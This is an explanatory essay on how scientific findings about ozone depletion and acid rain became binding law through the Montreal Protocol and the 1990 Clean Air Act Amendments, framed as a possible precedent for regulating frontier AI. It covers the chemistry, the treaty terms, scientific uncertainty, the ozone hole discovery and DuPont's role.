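# How ozone depletion and acid rain came under binding law, and what could carry over to frontier AI

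## What were the two problems, and what did the two laws require?

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty that limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 are a United States federal law that, among many other provisions, capped power plants' emissions of sulfur dioxide, a main cause of acid rain. Both turned findings in atmospheric chemistry into legal duties with numerical limits and deadlines. People who want binding rules for newer hazards, such as frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), therefore often cite them as proof that scientific consensus can produce law. How useful these precedents are for AI depends on how far the laws resulted from the science rather than from circumstances that AI may not share.

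### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. About 90% of the ozone in the atmosphere lies in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 kilometres up, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, or NOAA. There it shields the ground from harmful ultraviolet radiation.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are industrial gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and cleaning solvents. They are very stable, which made them useful and also made them dangerous. A CFC molecule that escapes at ground level reacts with almost nothing in the lower atmosphere, so winds spread it around the world and eventually carry it into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light is stronger there and breaks the molecule up, a process set out in NOAA's *What are the reactive halogen gases that destroy stratospheric ozone?*, a chapter of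 the guide by Salawitch, McBride and colleagues (2023), *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer*. The break-up releases chlorine, which then attacks ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Together, the two steps turn one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules. The chlorine atom is a catalyst because it comes out of the second step unchanged and can begin again. A single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, according to NOAA's *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?*. This is why a gas present only in trace amounts could deplete the ozone layer.

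Away from the poles, ozone loss is slower because most of the chlorine that CFCs release ends up in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, "reservoir" gases that do not react with ozone directly. Over Antarctica, clouds form every year in the extreme cold of the polar winter, and reactions on the cloud particles turn nearly all of the reservoir gas into chlorine monoxide (ClO) and related reactive gases. When the sun returns, pairs of ClO molecules join, sunlight splits them, and the freed chlorine destroys more ozone. This cycle does not need free oxygen atoms, which are scarce there. At high ClO levels, NOAA estimates that up to 2 to 3% of the ozone is lost per day. Bromine speeds the loss further, and much of it comes from halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

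The result is the ozone hole, the severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each southern spring, which British scientists first reported in 1985. The hole has begun to shrink. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992.

Less ozone overhead means that more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground, particularly UV-B, which damages DNA in skin cells. *Ozone Protection under Title VI of the Clean Air Act*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), lists the expected harms as more skin cancers and cataracts, and possible damage to marine life, plants and plastics. CFCs mix through the whole atmosphere, so no country could protect its own ozone by cutting only its own emissions.

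### How acid rain forms

Acid rain begins with two pollutants. Sulfur dioxide comes mostly from burning coal, which contains sulfur, and from smelting metal ores. Nitrogen oxides form when fuel burns hot enough for the nitrogen and oxygen in air to combine, in power plants and in car engines alike. In air and in cloud droplets both react further, through several intermediate steps, and the overall result is sulfuric acid and nitric acid:

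2 SO₂ + O₂ + 2 H₂O → 2 H₂SO₄

4 NO₂ + O₂ + 2 H₂O → 4 HNO₃

The acids reach the ground in rain, snow and fog, and as dry particles, which is why the statutory term is "acid deposition". When Congress acted, the United States emitted about 20 million tons of sulfur dioxide a year, mostly from electric utilities, according to EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*.

The reactions can take days, and the wind can carry the pollutants hundreds of miles in that time, so smoke from a Midwestern power plant may fall as acid on New York or Canada. Soils rich in limestone neutralise the acid, but where thin soils lie over granite, it runs into lakes and carries dissolved aluminium with it, which is toxic to fish. The brook trout of the Adirondack mountains in New York became the best-known victims, and a passage in the Congressional Record likened them to the canary in a coal mine. The acid also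 leaches calcium and other nutrients from forest soils and dissolves the limestone and marble of buildings and statues. EPA listed damage to lakes, forests, buildings and visibility as fact, but wrote only that acid rain was "suspected of damaging health".

Acid rain is a regional problem, with polluters upwind and victims downwind. A single country could reduce it substantially through its own laws, which it could not do with ozone depletion. The damage is also harder to trace to its source, because emissions from many smokestacks mix in the same cloud and two neighbouring lakes can respond differently to the same rain.

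### What the ozone treaties required

Governments dealt with ozone in two stages, beginning with a framework treaty, the Vienna Convention of 22 March 1985. It mainly required parties to observe, do research and exchange information, according to the official British printing, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1990). Parties had to adopt controls only "should it be found" that activities under their jurisdiction were likely to cause harm by modifying the ozone layer. The convention set no numerical cut for any chemical, but it provided for later protocols that could.

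The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted on 16 September 1987, supplied the numbers. It covered five CFCs and three halons. Summaries of it often give dates that belong to later revisions, such as a complete end to CFCs by 1996. The original text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), was much milder:

| Step | Limit, as a share of the 1986 level | Starts |
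|---|---|---|
| CFC freeze | 100% | July 1989 |
| Halon freeze | 100% | January 1992 |
| First CFC cut | 80% | July 1993 |
| Second CFC cut | 50% | July 1998 |

The treaty set the two freezes to begin in the seventh and thirty-seventh months from its entry into force, which came on 1 January 1989. Elimination appears only in the preamble, as an "ultimate objective". The second cut would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of the parties' consumption, decided otherwise.

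The limits applied to each group of chemicals as a whole. Every substance had a weight, its ozone-depleting potential, and a country's consumption was the weighted sum

consumption = Σ weight × (production + imports − exports).

CFC-11 had a weight of 1.0 and CFC-115 a weight of 0.6, so a country that used 100 tonnes of each had a calculated level of 160 tonnes. The country could meet a target by cutting whichever CFC was easiest to replace and keeping the others longer. Production had separate limits, which allowed an extra 10% of the 1986 level (15% from 1998) to supply developing countries and to shift output between parties.

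Developing countries could delay every step by ten years as long as their consumption of the controlled chemicals stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person. For them, the CFC freeze would begin in 1999 and the 50% limit in 2008. The treaty also banned imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside it. From 1990, it required expert reviews at least every four years, and the parties could tighten the limits based on these reviews.

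### What the 1990 Amendments required

Title IV of the Amendments deals with acid rain. EPA's *Title IV-Acid Deposition Control* (2015) gives its purpose as cutting annual sulfur dioxide emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level and, together with the rest of the act, cutting nitrogen oxides by about 2 million tons. To limit sulfur dioxide, the law set a fixed supply of allowances, each a permit to emit one ton. From 2000 the EPA could issue utilities no more than 8.90 million allowances a year, apart from some bonus allowances and other exceptions. Owners could trade allowances or save unused ones for later, so a year's emissions could exceed the number of allowances issued for that year.

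The law phased in the limits, covering 110 large power plants from 1995 and about 2,000 utilities from 2000, according to EPA. A formula set each plant's share by multiplying its average fuel use in 1985–1987 by a standard emission rate of 2.5 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units (Btu, a measure of heat) in the first phase and 1.2 pounds in the second. A plant that burned 20 trillion Btu of fuel a year would receive 25,000 allowances a year in the first phase and 12,000 in the second, before any bonuses. EPA gave most allowances away for free. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* generally entitled new plants to no allowances. From 2000, new plants had to obtain them from existing holders, so emissions from growth in electricity supply had to fit under the cap.

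Plants had to install monitors that measured their emissions continuously. If a plant emitted more than its allowances covered, its owner had to pay $2,000 for each excess ton and offset the excess the following year. For nitrogen oxides, the law required the EPA to write emission rules for boilers instead of setting a cap of this kind.

Title VI of the same act wrote the CFC phase-out into American law. For CFCs and halons, the U.S. Code limits each producer to 85% of its baseline output in 1991, 50% in 1995 and 15% from 1997, and bans production from 2000. The 1987 treaty had required the cut to 50% only from mid-1998 and had not banned production. Governments had revised the treaty in June 1990, before the act passed, and EPA describes the American end dates as similar to the revised ones, with stricter interim limits. Title VI also set an end date of 2030 for HCFCs, substitutes that deplete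 ozone less than CFCs do.

### The two cases side by side, 1974–1992

The ozone and acid rain debates ran in parallel for most of this period. NOAA dates the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone to 1974. Congress ordered a ten-year research programme on acid rain in the Acid Precipitation Act of June 1980 (U.S. Code, 1994). In 1989, according to the EPA, President George H. W. Bush sent Congress the proposal that became the 1990 law. In July 1992, the EPA issued a final rule to carry out the limits on CFCs and similar chemicals in Title VI of that law (EPA, *The Accelerated Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances*).

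| Year | Ozone | Acid rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland propose that CFCs threaten the ozone layer | |
| 1977 | The UN Environment Programme issues a World Plan of Action on the ozone layer | |
| 1980 | | Congress authorises the research programme known as NAPAP |
| 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention (March); British scientists report the ozone hole | |
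| 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol (September) | |
| 1988 | An international panel reports on ozone trends | |
| 1989 | The Protocol takes effect (January); the CFC freeze begins (July) | Bush proposes new clean air legislation (June) |
| 1990 | Governments tighten the Protocol (June); Title VI becomes law (November) | Title IV becomes law (November) |
| 1992 | The halon freeze begins (January); the EPA issues a final rule on the phase-out (July) | The EPA must publish final allowance lists by the end of the year |

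### What "consensus" can mean, and what else might explain the laws

Scientific consensus is broad agreement among qualified researchers, who can agree on one question and still disagree on another. Three questions matter here. The first is mechanism, or whether chlorine from CFCs can destroy ozone and whether sulfur dioxide turns into acid. The second is attribution, or whether the pollutant caused the observed damage, such as the ozone hole or a lake without trout. The third is the size of the present and future harm, measured in cancers, dead lakes or dollars.

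Neither law's text depends on an agreed figure for the damage. The preamble to the Montreal Protocol covers mechanism and expected harm, stating that emissions "can significantly deplete" ozone and are likely to have adverse effects, and it calls the controls precautionary. It does not mention the ozone hole, which had been in the literature for two years. Congress was more specific about sources, naming fossil fuel combustion as the principal one. It found that acid deposition "represents a threat" but did not estimate how large.

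Consensus is also only one of five candidate explanations. An enabling condition is a circumstance that made a binding law more likely, whether or not the law could have passed without it. The other four candidates are:

- **A shocking discovery.** The ozone hole appeared in print two years before the Montreal Protocol. That timing is suggestive, but it does not show that negotiators acted because of it.
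- **Substitutes.** Cuts are easier to accept when something else can do the job. Congress included in its findings that economically feasible controls for acid rain already existed.
- **Industry support.** Companies that expect to profit from a rule, or at least to survive it, have less reason to fight it. The hard part is the order of events, since a company may change its position only once it sees a law coming.
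- **Market-based design.** Trading lets the firms that can cut pollution most cheaply do most of the cutting, which may weaken opposition. People usually associate it with acid rain, but it had a place in the ozone regime too: the 1987 treaty let smaller producing countries transfer production quotas to one another, and under the EPA's 1992 rule companies could trade their CFC allowances.

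## What did scientists know when the Montreal Protocol was signed?

When governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, atmospheric chemists broadly agreed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone, but there was no consensus on the size of the harm. Nobody had yet confirmed a loss of ozone over populated latitudes, and researchers were still arguing about what caused the ozone hole. The best evidence on both points came out in the six months after the signing.

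### A theory with shifting forecasts, 1973–1984

In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan were studying the possible effects of chemicals from NASA's rockets. They worked out that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting for decades. This seemed a minor worry because scientists thought the stratosphere contained very little free chlorine, according to *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005). Richard Benedick, who had been the treaty's chief American negotiator, gave this account to a Senate committee.

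Scientists identified the missing source of chlorine within a year. James Lovelock, a British scientist, had invented an instrument that could measure traces of CFCs, and he found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history of the chemical company DuPont's part in the ozone debate. In June 1974, Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, reported in *Nature* that they could find no process in the lower atmosphere that would remove the gases quickly. They wrote that the gases would last 40 to 150 years and break up only in the stratosphere, where they would release the chlorine that Stolarski and Cicerone had lacked. They added that chemists knew almost nothing about how chlorine reacts on particles in the stratosphere, a gap that later proved very important.

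The National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, estimated how much ozone would disappear. In September 1976 it accepted the hypothesis but advised the government to wait before regulating, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. The academy put the eventual loss at 7.5%. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that another academy panel raised the estimate to 16.5% in 1979 and expected half of the loss within 30 years. A British government report from about the same time considered such estimates to be of doubtful significance.

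The academy then came down to between 2 and 4%. That figure appears in a comparison of forecasts by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter of a large international assessment from 1985. Their own result was higher again:

| Year | Source of the forecast | Eventual loss of total ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | National Academy of Sciences | 7.5% |
| 1979 | National Academy of Sciences | 16.5% |
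| 1981 | World Meteorological Organization | 5–9% |
| 1984 | National Academy of Sciences | 2–4% |
| 1985 | International assessment | 5–8% |

All of these figures estimate the level at which ozone would settle in the distant future if CFC emissions continued at a constant rate. The estimates changed mostly because chemists measured reaction rates more accurately in the laboratory and modellers added reactions they had overlooked. Each correction changed the balance among dozens of linked reactions.

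Scientists could also only estimate how a given loss of ozone would affect people. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported a rule of thumb that ultraviolet radiation rises by about 2% for every 1% of ozone lost. It also reported a 1982 academy estimate that each 1% loss would cause 12,000 to 30,000 more cases of skin cancer. The implied totals ranged widely, from 24,000 cases for a 2% loss at the lower rate to 495,000 for a 16.5% loss at the higher rate.

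American policy roughly followed the forecasts. After the academy's high estimate, the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend its limits on CFCs beyond spray cans to other uses, and eventually to ban the chemicals. Maxwell and Briscoe write that the pressure for this faded as the academy's estimates fell, though they note that the new Reagan administration disliked such rules anyway.

Direct measurements did not help the case for regulation. Groups at the University of Wisconsin, Princeton University and DuPont each looked for a trend in ground-station readings for 1970–1979 and found slight increases in ozone, all within the margin of error. The estimates were +0.8%, +1.7% and +1.0%, with margins of 1.35, 2.0 and 1.2 percentage points, according to a 1981 industry assessment on file at the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP).

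### What the 1985 assessment settled

NASA and NOAA began the international assessment in 1984 with UNEP, the World Meteorological Organization and several European partners. About 150 scientists worked on it for more than a year. The result, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, filled three volumes and nearly 1,100 pages, by Benedick's count.

For the chapter on forecasts, Johnston and colleagues asked modelling groups to run the same scenarios with the same reaction rates, so that any differences in the results would come from the models. Six groups, including DuPont's, used one-dimensional models, which treat the atmosphere as a single column of air. For CFCs alone at 1980 emission rates, every group calculated a loss of ozone. Every model also predicted that 60 to 80% of the ozone around 40 kilometres up would disappear. The chapter describes the catalytic cycle of chlorine and ozone as established.

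Scientists no longer seriously disputed the mechanism or the altitude, 40 kilometres, where they expected to see its effects first. But the air there holds little ozone, so even a huge loss would barely change the total amount overhead, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Forecasts for that total still ranged widely. Newer two-dimensional models, which include latitude, gave a global average loss of about 9%, with roughly 4% in the tropics, 9% in temperate zones and 14% near the poles.

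Other gases complicated the forecasts further. Methane ties up some of the chlorine, and carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. When modellers assumed twice as much methane and carbon dioxide, 20% more nitrous oxide, and CFC emissions at about 80% of their level at the time, their one-dimensional models gave results ranging from a 3.5% loss of ozone to a 0.1% gain.

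Johnston and colleagues reported a test in which a computer ran one model hundreds of times, each time picking the reaction rates at random from their plausible ranges. For CFCs at the 1985 rate, the results within one standard deviation of the average ranged from an ozone loss of 0.3% to 11.1%. They warned readers not to be surprised if a 7% loss calculated in 1985 became 4% or 12% by 1988.

Policymakers could rely most on the forecast that sustained growth in CFC emissions would do a lot of harm, even if constant emissions might do little. If CFC emissions doubled, or chlorine in the stratosphere reached 15 parts per billion, the one-dimensional models gave ozone losses of 3 to 12% for any realistic increase in the other gases. If emissions grew by 3% a year, the loss reached 10% after 70 years and was still accelerating. Industry figures showed output of the two main CFCs rising by more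 than 7% in 1984 alone, according to UNEP's *Executive Summary of the Assessment of Ozone Layer Modification February 1986* (1986). One year's growth doesn't establish a trend, though, and output had only just returned to its 1977 level.

### The ozone hole, and why it surprised the modellers

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole on 16 May 1985 (EBSCO, *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer*). Their measurements at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, showed that springtime ozone had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. In October 1983 the reading dropped below 200 Dobson units for the first time. Two hundred units would make a layer of pure ozone 2 millimetres thick at ground-level pressure. The three scientists plotted the fall in ozone against the rise in CFCs and proposed that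 chlorine was the cause.

Governments had adopted the Vienna Convention on 22 March, eight weeks before the paper appeared, so the published discovery cannot explain why they agreed to a framework treaty. A few scientists knew of low readings by then. Shigeru Chubachi had measured about 200 units at Japan's Syowa station in October 1982 and reported the reading at a symposium in 1984, but its significance became clear only a year later, according to a WMO timeline. The paper could have influenced the Montreal Protocol, which was signed 28 months after it appeared.

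The size of the loss astonished modellers. Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on NASA's satellite measurements of ozone at the time, recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that modellers had expected total ozone to fall by about 1% per decade, too little to detect for ten years or more. Two-dimensional models did predict larger losses near the poles, but nothing on this scale. One predicted a loss of 2 to 3% over the South Pole by 1985, while the British paper reported reductions of up to 30% for 1980–84 compared with 1957–73.

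The models failed mainly because they covered only reactions between gases. The reaction that mattered most was this one:

ClONO₂ + HCl → HNO₃ + Cl₂

The two reservoir gases, chlorine nitrate and hydrogen chloride, can react to release chlorine molecules, which sunlight splits into atoms. Johnston and colleagues listed this reaction among the processes they left out. It is extremely slow in a gas but fast on the walls of laboratory equipment. They suspected that it might also happen on droplets of sulfuric acid in the stratosphere, but no one had done the experiments to show it. In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that such reactions take place on cloud particles in the polar winter.

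Ozone also responded to chlorine far more abruptly than anyone had assumed. In the two-dimensional models, ozone losses rose almost in proportion to chlorine up to 15 parts per billion. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica more than tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion without any visible effect, then ozone collapsed once chlorine passed about 2 parts per billion.

The 1985 assessment came too early to cover any of this. In it, Johnston and colleagues gave the British paper one paragraph and thought it premature to do more than "note it with great interest".

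### Did NASA's software throw the data away?

A popular story about the discovery of the ozone hole is largely wrong. According to the story, NASA's satellite had recorded the hole for years, but its software threw out the low readings as errors. Benedick repeated this account to the Senate in 2005.

Software for the Nimbus-7 satellite, launched in 1978, estimated ozone by comparing the light that the instruments received with 21 standard profiles, whose totals ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units. It could not reliably interpret readings far outside that range, so it flagged them but did not delete them. *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin, 2017) gives the threshold for flagging as 180 units.

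Computers were slow and NASA's processing ran about nine months behind, so the team at the Goddard Space Flight Center did not process the October 1983 readings until mid-1984. They noticed the mass of flagged points within hours, according to Bhartia and McPeters, and first suspected the ageing satellite. After ruling that out, they checked the readings against those from the ground station at the South Pole. The station had recorded about 300 units, which was a normal value and roughly twice what the satellite showed. The comparison misled the team because the station's operators had read the wrong channels on their instrument. The operators withdrew the figures in 1986. Good data from the South Pole reached Goddard in October 1984 and confirmed the satellite readings. The team submitted a conference abstract that December, five months before the British paper came out, and showed the first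 map of the hole in Prague in August 1985.

Another chance was missed when Shanklin wrote to NASA on 10 October 1983 to ask whether its satellites could confirm the low values at Halley. The letter went to a NASA centre in Virginia that did not manage the satellite instruments, and there is no record that anyone there forwarded it to Goddard.

Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, and Farman's account was more critical. In an oral history interview that a reader quoted in a comment on Gavin's article, Farman complained that the software had flagged about 70% of the October data while nobody was checking. But the December 1984 abstract is strong evidence for Bhartia and McPeters's account. Gavin concludes that poor communication between separate groups of researchers caused the delay, and this fits the dated documents better than the claim that the software hid the data.

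The NASA map had a political effect of its own. It showed that the drop in readings at one remote station was part of a hole as large as a continent. Rowland borrowed a copy and passed it to the *New York Times*, which printed it on 7 November 1985.

### What was still open in September 1987

The diplomats knew how incomplete the evidence was. On 1 December 1986 UNEP issued a summary of the science for the working group drafting the protocol. It reported that statistical analysis had found no significant trend in total ozone worldwide. It put ozone loss in the middle and upper stratosphere between 1970 and 1980 at 2 to 3%, a result that depended on a correction for airborne particles. It also reported the drop of about 40% over Antarctica in October, but said the cause "has not been established", so the implications for the rest of the world were unknown.

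Benedick describes the evidence even more cautiously. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in industrial countries live. At existing emission levels, the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years. No one had measured a rise in ultraviolet radiation at the ground, and the measurements that existed showed a decrease. Most scientists regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes.

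Researchers had two serious alternatives to chlorine for explaining the ozone hole. Some thought that ozone-poor air was rising from below into the polar stratosphere, and others linked the losses to the solar cycle. Farman considered the first idea weak from the start, because weather balloons at Halley had shown no shift in winds or temperatures in the years when ozone fell. His argument persuaded few of the idea's supporters. Scientists needed measurements from inside the hole to settle the question, and aircraft that could take them were already flying when the protocol was signed in September 1987.

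### The Antarctic flights and the Ozone Trends Panel

While negotiators in Montreal worked on their last compromises, a large scientific expedition was sampling the air over Antarctica with balloons, satellites, a DC-8 fitted out as a laboratory and a converted U-2 spy plane. The instruments found plenty of reactive chlorine where ozone was disappearing, as expected if chlorine was destroying the ozone. About two weeks after the signing, the scientists announced preliminary results, reporting high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal drop in ozone up to that time. Gavin regards the flights as definitive evidence for the chlorine explanation.

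The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists, had taken on the question of whether ozone was falling in the rest of the world. The panel reanalysed nearly all the data from ground stations and satellites, whereas most reviews of this kind summarise published papers. It had to do this because the expected trend was small, and an instrument that drifts by a few percent can hide such a trend or create a false one.

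In March 1988, the panel reported that ozone had declined by small but significant amounts between 1969 and 1986 over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere, including North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan. Ground stations between 26 and 64 degrees north recorded winter losses of about 2.7% per decade from 1970 to 1991. The textbook *Chemistry and the Environment* describes the panel's report as the first broadly based consensus that ozone had fallen over much of the globe by more than natural variation could explain.

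Accounts differ on whether the panel also agreed on the cause. Benedick told the Senate that the panel had implicated CFCs and halons "beyond dispute", in Antarctica and elsewhere. The sociologist Grundmann (2018) argues in *Ozone and climate governance* that the panel agreed on the global decline but not on its cause. Both can be partly right. The flights had settled the cause of the Antarctic losses. Over the northern hemisphere, the panel had ruled out natural variations such as the solar cycle, which made CFCs the leading explanation, but it had no comparable direct evidence that chlorine was destroying ozone there.

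The findings also suggested that the treaty governments had just signed was too weak. Its negotiators had relied on models that predicted neither the ozone hole nor the extent of losses elsewhere, so those models were probably underestimating future losses too. Chlorine in the stratosphere was at about 3 parts per billion and rising. Benedick explains that holding it at that level would have made the ozone hole permanent, and that recovery required reducing it to 2 parts per billion or less. The treaty's halving of CFC use could not achieve that. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs.

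### A legal standard that did not require proof

American law had allowed action on this kind of evidence since 1977. In that year's amendments to the Clean Air Act, Congress instructed the EPA to control any substance that in its administrator's judgment "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere, if the effect could also reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare. The EPA did not have to show that ozone had already declined, that more ultraviolet light was reaching the ground or that anyone had fallen ill. Grundmann (2012) stresses in *Ozone Histories of Convenience* that the agency could have shown none of these things in 1977.

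In the same amendments, Congress also ordered NOAA to monitor the stratosphere continuously "for the purpose of early detection" of changes and to report every two years.

The 1977 amendments probably did not cause the American ban on CFCs in most spray cans, although Grundmann credits them with it. The Food and Drug Administration and the EPA had proposed that phase-out in October 1976, and several agencies announced joint plans in May 1977, but Congress did not pass the amendments until August. The new standard mattered more later, because under it a low forecast such as the academy's 2 to 4% could weaken the political case for regulation without removing the EPA's power to regulate. By mid-1986, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, both a senior DuPont environmental manager and the head of the CFC industry's lobbying group believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry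 acted first. At that point no one had confirmed a global loss of ozone or the cause of the hole.

### How much did agreement among scientists matter?

Benedick testified that international scientific consensus was "essential" to the treaty, but also that the case for controls rested on "unproven scientific theories". These statements are consistent only if the consensus concerned something narrower than the damage. By 1986 governments shared a body of data and an account of the chemistry, so their delegates did not have to argue about whether chlorine destroys ozone. They still had to decide how much risk to accept, and on this they disagreed sharply. The European Community opposed strong controls until late in the talks.

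Peter Haas, a political scientist, credits an "epistemic community" of experts. *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, an article from the Geneva science-diplomacy organisation GESDA, explains that Haas uses the term for scientists who agree on the evidence and share values and policy goals. Rowland, who campaigned for a ban on CFCs from the 1970s, fits this description well. So does the 1985 assessment, in which scientists from many countries worked together under American leadership. But the explanation does not fit the timing well, because Rowland and others had been pressing for controls since the mid-1970s and made little progress in the early 1980s. Something else must account for the change after 1985. The obvious candidate is the discovery of the ozone hole, but the GESDA article mistakenly dates the first observation to two months after the treaty, when the British paper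 reporting it had been in print for more than two years.

Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, gives more weight to authoritative assessments, in which a large group of experts jointly reviews the evidence and states what it supports. The dates favour this view more than the others. The 1985 assessment was finished before serious bargaining began, and UNEP's summary gave negotiators similar forecasts. Industry also used the work. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, used models and assumptions much like the assessment's and concluded that growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. DuPont's management accepted their advice that production should stay at existing levels. Yet the assessment had not found a decline in total ozone, and its forecasts for constant emissions included almost no loss. It most clearly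 supported a limit on growth. The treaty's 50% cut went well beyond that, so the science cannot fully explain it.

Grundmann (2006), in *Ozone and climate*, makes the strongest case against the idea that scientific consensus produced the treaty. He argues that governments can adopt ambitious policies without consensus, and that pressure from leading countries and a general expectation of action matter more. In later work, he adds that American producers, having already lost their spray-can market, wanted their European rivals to face the same limits. He also notes that the Ozone Trends Panel, perhaps the most important source on long-term depletion, reported after the treaty. The record supports him on attribution and the size of the harm, but not on mechanism, because the chemistry was already well established. It is hard to imagine governments restricting a valuable group of chemicals if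 modellers had still disagreed about whether CFCs could destroy ozone.

The sequence of laws also counts somewhat against Grundmann, because each step in the law followed a step in the evidence. In March 1985, when forecasts of ozone loss were low and no loss had been measured, governments agreed only to cooperate. In 1987, when the assessment was complete but the hole was still unexplained, they agreed to cut CFCs by half. After the flights and the Trends Panel, they agreed to end production, and DuPont decided in March 1988 to give up CFCs. But substitutes were improving over the same years, so the sequence alone cannot show how much of the tightening came from the science.

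Maxwell and Briscoe explain the change after 1985 differently. They argue that the ozone hole broke the policy stalemate for political rather than scientific reasons, since the scientific argument over its cause was getting more heated at the time. In the spring of 1986 environmental groups called for immediate cuts, and David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council warned of an emergency that would make the Chernobyl nuclear accident look like "a trash fire at the county dump". Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that a slow decline on a graph would never have attracted as much attention as a picture of a hole.

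Bhartia and McPeters are less sure. They note that plans to phase out the chemicals predate the discovery of the ozone hole, and that the signing in 1987 was "arguably" not directly influenced by it, though they have no doubt that the hole later helped the public and politicians to accept the treaty's demands. The negotiators' documents fit this caution, since UNEP's summary described the implications of the Antarctic losses for global ozone as unknown. But even without settling a scientific question, the hole could influence voters, regulators and companies within each country, and the clearest signs of a shift in 1986 come from these groups in the United States. DuPont's decision shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Its scientists based their forecasts on the 1985 assessment, which barely mentioned the hole, but they began their review of the evidence a year after the discovery,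 when the company was well aware that the political mood had changed.

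## Did substitutes and industry support come before the treaty or because of it?

Chemists knew most of the molecules that could replace CFCs long before governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, but companies had not turned most of them into products that a refrigerator maker could buy. Industry's support came partly before the treaty and partly after. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, accepted a limit on emissions a year before the signing, when it expected American regulation anyway. It agreed to stop making CFCs only in March 1988, six months after the signing.

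### The pledge and the boycott

DuPont sold CFCs under the name Freon. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe. In 1972, two years before Molina and Rowland published their theory, DuPont invited other manufacturers to a meeting to discuss where the gases went. Nineteen companies then formed a panel that eventually paid for at least $20 million of outside research, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), an account by people who worked on the phase-out.

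After the theory was published, DuPont asked politicians to wait two or three years for better evidence. In 1975 it promised to stop making CFCs if "credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". It did not specify in the pledge how large the threat had to be or who would judge the research. DuPont also warned of the cost of acting too soon, estimating that CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

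Consumers and consumer brands moved faster than the government. Molina and Rowland had called for a boycott of CFC spray cans, and in 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFC propellants. Other big brands followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Three federal agencies banned CFC propellants in March 1978, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993). Andersen and colleagues write that almost every American company had already switched by then. The switch was easy because hydrocarbon propellants cost less than CFCs, and pumps, creams and roll-on sticks needed no propellant at all.

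The loss of the spray-can market left American producers with more factory capacity than customers, which kept their prices flat after inflation for more than ten years. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that these producers lost about 20% of the global market. Most European governments rejected a similar ban, and producers there, such as Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France, kept their aerosol customers. In 1986 the European Community produced about 440,000 tonnes of the main CFCs and the United States about 300,000, according to industry estimates in Hansard (1987), the record of the British Parliament.

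### The research that DuPont dropped

DuPont began looking for substitutes in the mid-1970s and published its findings in 1980. It had found several compounds that were safe enough for the ozone layer and had the right physical properties for some uses of CFCs. It then stopped funding the work. The pressure for new rules had faded, and no customer would pay more for a gas that did the same job. Richard Heckert, who later became DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

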